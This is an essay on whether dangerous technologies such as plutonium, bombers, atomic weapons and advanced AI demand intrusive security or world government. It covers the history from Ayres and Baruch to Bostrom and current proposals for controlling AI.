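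The American environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote in 1977 that more nuclear power stations "must lead society toward authoritarianism", and that safe reliance on them as the main source of energy might be possible only in a totalitarian state. In the same year the writer Robert Jungk published *Der Atomstaat* (*The Nuclear State* in English). *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*, from the Robert Jungk Bibliothek, quotes his prediction that once there were enough reactors and waste stores, the need for strict surveillance would permanently mark the political climate. He expected governments to combine public and private databases into a single system to watch citizens.

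Jungk's example was Klaus Traube, who managed the company building a breeder reactor at Kalkar in West Germany. The domestic intelligence service wrongly suspected him of passing secrets to sympathisers of terrorists and illegally bugged his home. The case shows that a democratic government could violate a nuclear manager's rights in the way Ayres feared. However, the news magazine Der Spiegel exposed the operation and the interior minister later resigned, which would have been unlikely in a police state.

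Winner used Ayres's study as an example of how a technology's operating needs might spread into public life. He thought supporters of nuclear power were "dead wrong" to believe that better designs could fix its social effects. But leaving plutonium in the spent fuel is a design choice that removes most of the danger Ayres described.

### The plutonium economy that few countries built

In 1977 the plutonium economy still seemed close. Bell (1977), in *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy*, expected reprocessing to become "a commercial reality" soon. That April, President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. He feared that other countries would use the technology to make bombs, as India had done in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had helped it build. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but uranium was now cheap and electricity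 companies were cancelling reactors, so the industry did not revive reprocessing.

Early forecasts of nuclear growth were far too high. According to *The Non-State Adversary*, a 1977 chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment, the debate began with projections of 2,000 American reactors and more than a million plutonium workers by 2020. The country has fewer than 100 reactors, and almost none of them has used recycled plutonium. West Germany finished the Kalkar breeder reactor but never started it. Britain separated about 140 tonnes of plutonium and put nearly all of it in storage.

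Hayes's forecast applied to nuclear power with or without plutonium, and it failed. France has generated more than 60 percent of its electricity in reactors every year since the mid-1980s, and nuclear power is its largest source of energy. Sweden's share has mostly been between 30 and 50 percent. Voters in both countries have repeatedly voted their governments out of office.

France also comes closest to a test of Ayres's argument. It separates roughly ten tonnes of plutonium a year at La Hague, in Normandy, and armed convoys take it about a thousand kilometres by road to a fuel factory in the south. Some twenty French reactors have used the fuel. France has remained a democracy throughout, though this trade is much smaller than the one Speth and colleagues expected in the United States.

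### How far the guards' powers reached

In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* (1978), Weinberg proposed putting a thousand American reactors and their fuel plants on about a hundred isolated sites. The sites would need something like wartime security, but he hoped to confine the loss of freedom to 5,000 square miles and perhaps 200,000 staff.

Much of the security that followed stays near nuclear plants. Diamond (1981) describes American sites with barriers, alarms, surveillance and guards who could use deadly force. American operators now also check the background and psychological fitness of anyone who works unescorted inside. In Britain, armed officers of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary have police powers at nuclear sites, within five kilometres of them, and wherever they escort nuclear material.

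France made details of plutonium shipments a defence secret in 2003, after Greenpeace had publicised the routes. In 2006 an investigator working for EDF, the state-controlled electricity company, hacked a Greenpeace campaigner's computer. A court fined EDF €1.5 million, but an appeal court later cleared the company and convicted only one of its security staff. *The Setting* (1981), part of a law review symposium, reports that US authorities used surveillance and infiltration against nuclear "terrorists", a label they applied broadly.

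Plutonium may not have caused all of these intrusions, since governments and companies sometimes spy on protesters even when no nuclear material is involved. For example, an undercover British officer infiltrated a group of climate campaigners who planned to occupy a coal-fired power station in 2009, and the police arrested 114 people.

No one is known to have stolen enough plutonium for a bomb from a civilian plant, so no country has had to test the most alarming part of Ayres's argument. The Office of Technology Assessment listed 288 threats and incidents at American nuclear sites and offices between 1969 and 1975, 240 of them bomb threats. The office found no evidence that any criminal or terrorist group had ever tried to get bomb material.

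Government responses to ordinary terrorism give some idea of what might follow a theft. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, police searched about twenty blocks of a suburb house by house for one man. After gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency that lasted almost two years. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant, and officials put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a United Nations conference. Ayres was probably right that a stolen bomb would lead to mass searches. But such searches need not end in dictatorship. France ended its emergency, although it made some of the powers permanent.

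### False forecasts and untested ones

Hayes made a false forecast, while Ayres made a conditional forecast whose condition most countries never met. A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose that somebody in 1975 put the chance of a plutonium economy in the United States at 80 percent. He thought a police state would be 70 percent likely if it arrived and 5 percent likely if it did not. His overall forecast of a police state would have been

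0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57, or 57 percent.

Neither the plutonium economy nor the police state arrived. That is a good reason to doubt his judgement about the energy industry, but it is almost no evidence for or against the 70 percent. It would be a mistake to count the conditional forecast as either a failure or a success.

Anybody whose forecast fails can also excuse it afterwards by saying it depended on something that never happened, so a condition should count only if the writer stated it beforehand. Ayres stated his conditions throughout his article, but Hayes stated none, so his defenders would have to add one for him. Jungk is harder to judge because he wrote of reactors and waste passing "a certain stage" without saying how many reactors or how much waste he meant.

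Warnings about a technology can also help prevent its adoption. In May 1977 the British government answered the Flowers report in Parliament, promising to consider security when designing nuclear systems, partly to limit measures that might threaten civil liberties (Hansard, 1977). In December a member of Parliament asked for an assurance that no decision to create a plutonium-based economy would be made without full regard to those liberties (Hansard, *Nuclear Energy*, 1977). Such warnings probably made the use of plutonium harder to justify, though cost and the fear of spreading nuclear weapons did far more to stop it.

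### Guarding AI models, chips and users

Some people now want comparable security for advanced AI. They worry most about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and perhaps use it to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments.

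In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced stricter protections for its most capable model. Two people must approve access to the model's weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in 28 hours at ten megabytes a second, but would need nearly four months at a hundred kilobytes a second, which gives the company time to notice. The limit matters because copying leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. In 2025 most leading Western developers also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to protect the weights of their riskiest models.

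These measures apply only inside the company, as Weinberg wanted. Most vetting of staff does too, though it can also affect employees' lives outside work. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had introduced fingerprint scans and restricted what staff could learn about one another's projects. In China, DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel, according to The Information.

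Chip tracking reaches further, but it mainly affects businesses. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Reuters reported in 2025 that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments to catch smugglers. The chipmaker Nvidia has developed optional software that can report roughly where its chips are. Most people will never own a data-centre chip, so tracking these chips intrudes on them very little. Tracking home computers would be more intrusive. American rules have restricted exports of one powerful gaming card to certain countries since 2023, but they do not involve monitoring its owners.

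AI companies monitor members of the public directly, using software that checks their conversations for signs of dangerous use. These checks do catch some of it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped a Chinese state-sponsored group from using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. But ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by then, 4,000 times the size of Weinberg's staff of 200,000.

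A case in Canada shows how such monitoring can grow. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whose conversations involved gun violence, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI said it would refer more cases to the police. Few people would object to a report that might have prevented those deaths. Ayres had expected similar pressure on courts and legislatures, which would find it hard to refuse more surveillance when a mistake could be catastrophic. In February 2026 OpenAI also began asking people who wanted fuller access to its models for advanced cybersecurity work to verify their identity.

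This checking is still very different from secret policing, because a company's software does most of it, users can know about it in advance, and they can choose another company. The risk to civil liberties will depend largely on when police can see the conversations and whether they need a warrant.

Ayres's argument depended on a dangerous material entering wide commercial use. AI is already in wide commercial use, so nobody can avoid the problem by cancelling it, the way governments cancelled breeder reactors, but people disagree about how dangerous the models are. Guarding one model's weights achieves little if another developer publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model. To control a published model, a government would have to watch the people who might run it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered surveillance of whole populations as a response to dangers of this kind.

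Developers may be able to prevent some of this through design, much as most countries left their plutonium in the spent fuel. For the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, researchers removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model learned little about the subject, even after considerable later efforts to teach it, and its other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But a user could still supply the missing facts in a conversation, and the method would not work as well for hacking, because finding and fixing software faults takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them.

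## Aircraft and atomic bombs as arguments for world government

Nobody has the authority to order governments to disarm. Between the world wars, many people in Britain and France argued that bomber aircraft had made this intolerable. After 1945, scientists and others said the same of the atomic bomb.

### The bomber and the international air force

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, the former and future British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He said fighters could not find the attackers in so vast a sky, so the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own. Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, traces this fear to the theory of the "knock-out blow", which a retired air officer popularised in The Times in 1922. The theory was that thousands of bombers would attack cities with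 explosives and poison gas as soon as war began, and that Britain might collapse within weeks, with millions dead.

Airliners could also carry bombs, so abolishing air forces did not look like a solution. If every country scrapped its bombers, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest air force. Most plans therefore put both military and civil aviation under international control.

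The French Delegation (1932) took such a plan to the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva that February. Countries would hand their heaviest bombers to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations (UN). They could keep medium bombers only if they promised to lend them to the League against an aggressor, and could keep light aircraft unconditionally. Only an international service under the League could build and fly large airliners, which the League could requisition at any time. A country under illegal air attack could use all its aircraft at once if it notified the League. The plan may not have been sincere. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support in the French archives for a contemporary's charge that the French "did not mean to disarm at all".

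In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a British politician who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, proposed a League of Nations force of about 1,000 aircraft for Europe. It would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries were spending on their air forces. The commander would come from a small country such as Sweden, because no great power would trust a rival's officer. Noel Baker wanted fighters and no bombers. He agreed with Baldwin that fighters could not stop purpose-built bombers, but thought they could stop converted airliners, the only threat left once national air forces were gone.

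Another British scheme would have given a single company, World Airways, every airliner and aerodrome. No country could supply more than a tenth of its staff. The public would buy shares at post offices, and the company could not insure its aircraft against war, so a war anywhere would cost ordinary shareholders money.

The idea of an international air police force had wide support. The Labour Party promised in its 1935 manifesto to propose one, and Winston Churchill became president of the British section of a society that campaigned for one. But supporters disagreed about whether such a force needed a government above it. J. M. Spaight, an Air Ministry official, thought the League of Nations would have to become a "super-State" first. Bertrand Russell welcomed that prospect and wrote in 1936 that permanent peace required one world government that owned all aircraft. The socialist journalist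 H. N. Brailsford feared that a League with its own armed force would create an international despotism.

The Geneva conference made no progress after Germany walked out in October 1933. In June 1935 the British minister Anthony Eden told Parliament that pressing for more talks on the air police plan would serve no useful purpose for the time being (Hansard 1935). By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would never join. The plan was meant to end the arms race, but L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore, calculated that the air police would now need some 3,000 aircraft to be a third stronger than the largest national air force.

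International control of civil aviation was proposed once more in 1944, when 54 countries met in Chicago to make rules for postwar air travel. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and run the main routes. The Australian Government's *Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944), a cable to New Zealand's prime minister, had already noted that the United States and the Soviet Union opposed this. A New Zealand newspaper report, *Aviation Control*, records that only the two sponsors voted against dropping the idea. The conference instead founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards but runs no airline. The UN Charter of 1945 asked members to keep air force units ready for the UN's use, but the great powers never agreed on the terms, and the UN never got an air force.

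The argument's technical premise, that national air defence was impossible, was wrong or at least premature. In 1940 Britain used radar to direct its fighters to German bombers, and this defence worked well enough for the country to survive. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, far fewer than the theory predicted. Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand Germans, yet neither population forced its government to surrender.

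### The atomic bomb and the choice between one world and none

The atomic bomb came much closer to being the weapon that people had feared in 1932. Zaidi, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, argues that the earlier plans for aviation laid the foundation for the response to it. The argument for world government had five steps:

1. No country can defend its cities against atomic bombs.
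2. No country can keep the bomb to itself for long.
3. Powerful sovereign states sooner or later go to war with one another.
4. A war fought with atomic bombs would destroy civilisation.
5. People must therefore create a world authority strong enough to prevent war, or face ruin.

This is a requirement claim about surviving the bomb, not about using it.

The best-known statement of the argument that atomic bombs made world government necessary was *One World or None* (1946), a paperback of essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists and writers. It cost a dollar and sold 100,000 copies. *One World or None* was right that there was no defence against atomic bombs, since no country has yet built one that could stop a large nuclear attack. It was also right that the United States could not keep the bomb secret for long. General Leslie Groves, who had run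 the American bomb project, said in 1945 that foreign bombs were a problem for Americans' grandchildren, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

The weaker steps in the argument concern war. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes Einstein's view in 1945 that as long as there were sovereign nations with great power, "war is inevitable". Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, broadly agreed. In a 1946 article quoted in Common Dreams' *Oppenheimer and World Government*, he accepted that there could be no permanent peace without world government. Great powers had often fought each other, but never when both sides knew that they would probably lose their cities.

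Einstein (1947), in *Atomic War or Peace*, wanted a world government and hoped to limit its powers to security. Countries would keep only local police and pool the rest of their forces. Units would be mixed, as in Austria-Hungary, so that soldiers did not serve only in their home regions. Voters in each country would elect representatives by secret ballot, but the country would not otherwise have to be a democracy. If the Soviet Union refused to join, Einstein thought the others should start without it, keep no military secrets, let Soviet observers attend every meeting and allow it to join later.

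Einstein admitted that this was dangerous, because Soviet leaders might see the new government as an alliance against them. He also wanted to forbid members to leave, and accepted that this could lead to civil war. A world government might therefore replace wars between states with civil wars, possibly fought with atomic bombs. Until it existed, he thought the United States should keep its own bombs, but only to deter other countries from using theirs. He was sure that world government would come eventually, either by agreement or because one side won a third world war, but he gave no date.

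Others wanted the United States to use its temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Russell called on it to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace. One listener remembered one of his speeches as a call for an outright attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Russell later predicted in *The Future of Mankind* (1950) that, barring something unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of major weapons.

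In *The Struggle for the World* (Burnham, 1947), James Burnham accepted that atomic weapons had to be under one authority, but saw no hope that countries would agree on one in time. He thought only the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to impose it, so the choice was between a communist world empire and an American one. He wanted the United States to build its empire first, beginning with a union with Britain and its dominions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also proposed to bring down the Soviet state by political subversion and, if that failed, by air strikes on military targets.

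Burnham and Einstein started from much the same premises, but Burnham argued for an empire and Einstein for an elected assembly. Even if the bomb did require a single authority, that authority would not necessarily have to be democratic or make people safer. Burnham also ruled out a long stalemate between two nuclear powers, which is what happened.

### The plans of 1946

The American government proposed international control rather than a world government. A UN body would own or inspect atomic facilities but govern nothing else. In January 1946 the American government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity company. Oppenheimer led the experts who wrote most of the committee's report.

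The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspection alone would not be enough. If countries could legally own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was making fuel or preparing to make bombs. The report therefore proposed that only a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, could own them, which would make any national plant a violation whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its own soil would know that its rivals could seize others.

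President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch revised it and took it to the UN in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns all uranium mines and refineries, and every plant that could make bomb material | The Authority owns or manages the dangerous plants, and private companies can mine and refine | Countries keep their own mines and plants |
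| Inspection | The Authority licenses and inspects national power stations | The Authority also inspects or licenses private mines and refineries | A UN committee checks that countries obey the treaty |
| Punishment | No fixed penalties | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto remains |
| Order of steps | The United States hands over information, then plants, then bombs | A survey of Soviet resources comes first and American bombs go last | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |

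The order of steps was the hardest problem. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to asking the Russians to show their only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, before the Americans decided whether to go on with the game. Under the Gromyko plan, by contrast, the United States would lose its bombs within months and then have to rely on weak checks in a closed dictatorship.

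Under atomic disarmament, inspectors who could look everywhere would also learn where to aim a surprise attack, and inspectors who could not might miss a secret bomb factory. Disarmament would also make such a factory more valuable, because ten hidden bombs hardly matter when two countries have 1,000 each but could decide a war when nobody else has any. Frederick Dunn, who introduced *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), argued more generally that the more countries kept an agreement, the more a cheat stood to gain.

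Baruch argued mostly about the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto a distraction, because if a great power had broken the treaty, the others would have had to threaten war whatever the voting rules were. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

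Neither the American nor the Soviet government tried very hard to reach an agreement, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected to keep their lead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for what it might teach about AI, conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength on the two sides.

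The Acheson-Lilienthal report also relied on the Authority supplying power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb, but denaturing does not work as the planners believed. Lilienthal later rejected the whole approach. In lectures in 1963, which Zaidi quotes, he said that people had become "obsessed with the idea of a Single Solution" because the bomb was so overwhelming.

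### Two replies: deterrence and community

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale and the editor of *The Absolute Weapon*, accepted that there was no reliable defence against the bomb and that its secret would not last. He expected other countries to be making bombs within five to ten years. But he thought Oppenheimer was wrong to call the bomb a weapon for aggressors, because that assumed the attacker need not fear retaliation. A country that destroyed its enemy's cities would gain little if it lost its own a few hours later. Brodie wrote that the military's main purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

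He also pointed out that retaliation does not have to be certain. Suppose a leader would gain *G* from a surprise attack that went unanswered, would lose *L* if the victim struck back, and puts the chance of that at *r*. Attacking is worthwhile only if

(1 − *r*)*G* > *rL*, or *r* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the loss from retaliation would be nineteen times the gain from attacking, a leader should attack only if the chance of retaliation is below 5 percent. To deter an attack, the victim's bombs therefore have to survive it, and the attacker has to know that they will. In the 1960s both superpowers put missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find.

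Brodie thought war was still possible despite the bomb, and he admitted that desperate or irresponsible people might again come to rule powerful states. Deterrence also does not prevent accidents. He complained that campaigners for world government posed the choice on an "or else" basis and never asked whether their proposal was feasible. Orwell had made the same objection to H. G. Wells in 1941, when Wells wanted a world authority to control all aircraft. Holman quotes Orwell's reply that the whole question was how to get such an authority, since none of the five great military powers would submit to it.

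In *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that nations would not submit to a world government because people obey a government mainly when they already feel they belong to one community. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers, he wrote, but cannot hold together a society whose members do not want to belong to it. The thirteen American states had already fought a war together and shared a language and legal traditions when they adopted the constitution of 1787, which campaigners liked to cite as a precedent. Americans and Russians in 1949 had very little in common. Niebuhr doubted that fear of the bomb could create a sense of community between them, because communities had often formed out of fear of a common enemy but never, he thought, out of their members' fear of one another.

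Niebuhr's argument explains the failure of 1946 well, but it is too strong as a general rule. Kings governed France for centuries before most of their subjects spoke French, and the state did much to create the nation. Niebuhr could reply that those kings relied on force, and he accepted that tyranny could impose a government. Western Europe after 1950 is harder for him to explain. France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority partly because the French feared another German war, though both also feared the Soviet Union. Since 1958 a related body, Euratom, has legally owned its members' civil plutonium and enriched uranium, an arrangement the Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed for the whole world. International ownership was feasible among allies who had already decided not to fight, though France kept its weapons material out of the arrangement.

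### What countries built instead

The arms race that the scientists had predicted did happen. In 1947 the United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. By 1959 they had more than 10,000 between them. The world total reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. There are now around 12,000, and the United States and Russia own nearly nine tenths of them. Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have the rest.

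Parts of the 1946 plans returned in a weaker form. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not diverting material to weapons. Governments and companies still own the mines and plants, and the agency owns little more than a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections.

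Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The treaty helped limit the spread, but so did American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, which could otherwise have built their own weapons.

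Punishment has changed the least. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but its permanent members can still veto them, and countries have sometimes acted without the Council. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

The 1946 argument left out the possibility that separate states would deter one another and accept inspection of some activities but not others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*, a 2007 introduction to the book, praises its technical essays but says its contributors did not foresee the division of the world into two blocs and underestimated deterrence. Nuclear powers have also fought each other without using their bombs, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999 and May 2025. Einstein may have been right that sovereign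 states would go on fighting, but that did not mean every such war would become atomic.

### What eighty years without nuclear war show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk of nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰.

| Risk per year | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
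|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The record is strong evidence against forecasts of early ruin. In December 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a physicist, told American scientists that some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years at most. Even a 90 percent chance over that decade implies a risk of about 21 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of 80 peaceful years is one in a hundred million. When Russell's deadline passed in 2000, none of his three outcomes was near.

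The record is much weaker evidence about small risks. Suppose that in 1945 somebody thought yearly risks of 5 percent and 1 percent equally likely. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war is 1.7 percent at the higher risk and 45 percent at the lower, so the lower figure is now 27 times as likely as the higher one. But if the choice was between 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the chances are 45 percent and 92 percent, and the lower figure is only about twice as likely. The difference between those two risks matters a great deal, because a risk of 1 percent a year makes a nuclear war more likely than not within 70 years. The record therefore does not refute the claim, made by some campaigners for world government, that separate states would eventually blunder into one.

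The risk was not constant. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If the risk was one in three that year and 0.5 percent in each of the other 79 years, the chance of avoiding war over all 80 years was again 45 percent. The future would then look safer, provided leaders could avoid another such crisis.

A count of wars leaves out near misses, which also provide some evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was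 a false alarm.

It is hard to estimate the probability of nuclear war from such incidents. Optimists can argue that someone stopped the process each time, and that a single launch or report might not have led to war anyway. But if there were ten incidents and each had a 5 percent chance of causing war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 60 percent. The incidents make it harder to believe that the risk during the Cold War was very low.

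Survivor bias also makes it harder to judge the risk of nuclear war from the fact that none has happened. If such a war would kill everyone, anyone looking back on history will find that it hasn't happened, however great the risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed this problem for catastrophes in general in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Not everyone accepts that it makes the record worthless as evidence. If 1,000 planets each had a 10 percent yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 each had a 0.1 percent risk, then after 80 years probably none of the dangerous planets would have people left, but about 920 of the safer ones would. A survivor could infer that he is probably on a safer planet, though philosophers disagree about whether he may reason as if he were randomly chosen from all survivors.

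The bias is small for most nuclear wars. A war that destroyed a few cities, or even most of two countries, would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of such wars is evidence that they are not very likely in any given year. It is weaker evidence that a war that killed everyone is unlikely.

### Later arguments for a world state

Arguments for a world state continued after the scientists' movement ended. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that the world is moving towards a single body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his account, people and groups will fight to be recognised as equals, and more destructive weapons make it more dangerous to refuse them. He concluded that states will therefore accept common defence and eventually common authority, though they may keep their own cultures and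 local governments. He guessed that this would take one or two centuries.

He made a forecast with a rough date, whereas Einstein mostly made a demand. But nobody can test the forecast yet, and its mechanism has an obvious gap. Destructive weapons also help a state stay independent, because other countries are afraid to attack it. North Korea is poor and has few allies, yet its bombs make it much harder to absorb or coerce.

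Daniel Deudney defended a different kind of world union in *Bounding Power* (2007). He agreed with the scientists of 1946 that a state loses its main justification when it cannot protect its people from destruction, and he did not trust deterrence to last. But he thought that a world government with its own nuclear arsenal could become a tyranny that nobody could escape. He proposed that countries instead bind one another through arms control, as the parts of a federal republic check each other, until no one can launch a nuclear war quickly.

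Arms control treaties avoid Burnham's empire, and there is some evidence that they can work. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and Soviet leaders let in foreign inspectors, whom Stalin had refused. Together the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. But either government could still leave the treaty, and the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

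## AI as an argument for international control or a single project

The scientists of 1946 wanted international control of a weapon that only a large state could build. Some writers have since extended their argument to inventions that a few people could use, and others have applied it to AI.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The materials for an atomic bomb are very hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close its physics departments and ban glass, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method and some glass would escape the ban. A few people would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

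His general argument has four steps:

1. If people keep inventing things, they will at some point gain an ability that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present arrangements.
2. Under those arrangements, police cannot reliably stop small groups from preparing a crime, no authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
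3. Nobody can realistically stop all invention or change everyone's motives.
4. General protection against such inventions therefore requires both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Preventing it would require a global authority, because some inventions might give an advantage to whichever state attacked first, and good policing, because one person with an engineered virus could kill billions.

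Bostrom calls the first step an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Whether it is true depends on how easy future inventions are to use, how much harm each user can do, and whether a defence arrives in time. The claims about motives and policing in the other steps are also empirical, but whether people should accept the loss of privacy is a question of values.

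Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might use such a weapon, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000 possible attackers. Fifteen percent of that population is 1.2 billion people.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed to kill 1.2 billion people | Share of 8,000 attacks that police would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,000 | None |
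| 1 million | 1,200 | 85% |
| 100 million | 12 | 99.9% |

If better vaccines or shelters cut the deaths per attack from a million to 100,000, 800 million people might still die, but the world would stay below Bostrom's threshold, just as it would if police stopped 85 percent of the attackers. Only the case in the bottom row requires nearly perfect policing.

In Bostrom's example of such policing, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would check what it flagged. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He argues that governments might have to build the system in advance, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He admits that it could become a tool for "turnkey totalitarianism", and he does not say whether the benefits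 would outweigh that risk.

His conclusion is a conditional requirement claim, and it leaves open who would govern. He writes that, in theory, one superpower would be enough if it were strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. The atomic bomb had likewise led Einstein to argue for an elected assembly and Burnham to argue for an American empire. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early draft, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

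### What current proposals say AI requires

Bostrom mentions AI as one of several technologies that might give states a reason to strike first. Most current proposals for controlling AI concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The proposals differ greatly in whom they would put in charge.

| Proposal | Who would hold power | What they would check |
|---|---|---|
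| A treaty halting superintelligence | A council of the United States and China, which could admit others | Where AI chips are, what they are running, and what researchers are working on |
| An international monopoly | One international body that develops the most advanced AI | Whether anyone else is developing it |
| An inspection agency | National governments, which would agree on common standards | Whether countries and developers meet the standards |
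| One national project | A single government | Its own staff and security, with no foreign inspectors |
| Deterrence | Rival governments, each able to sabotage the others | One another's projects, by spying or by agreed inspection |

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building.

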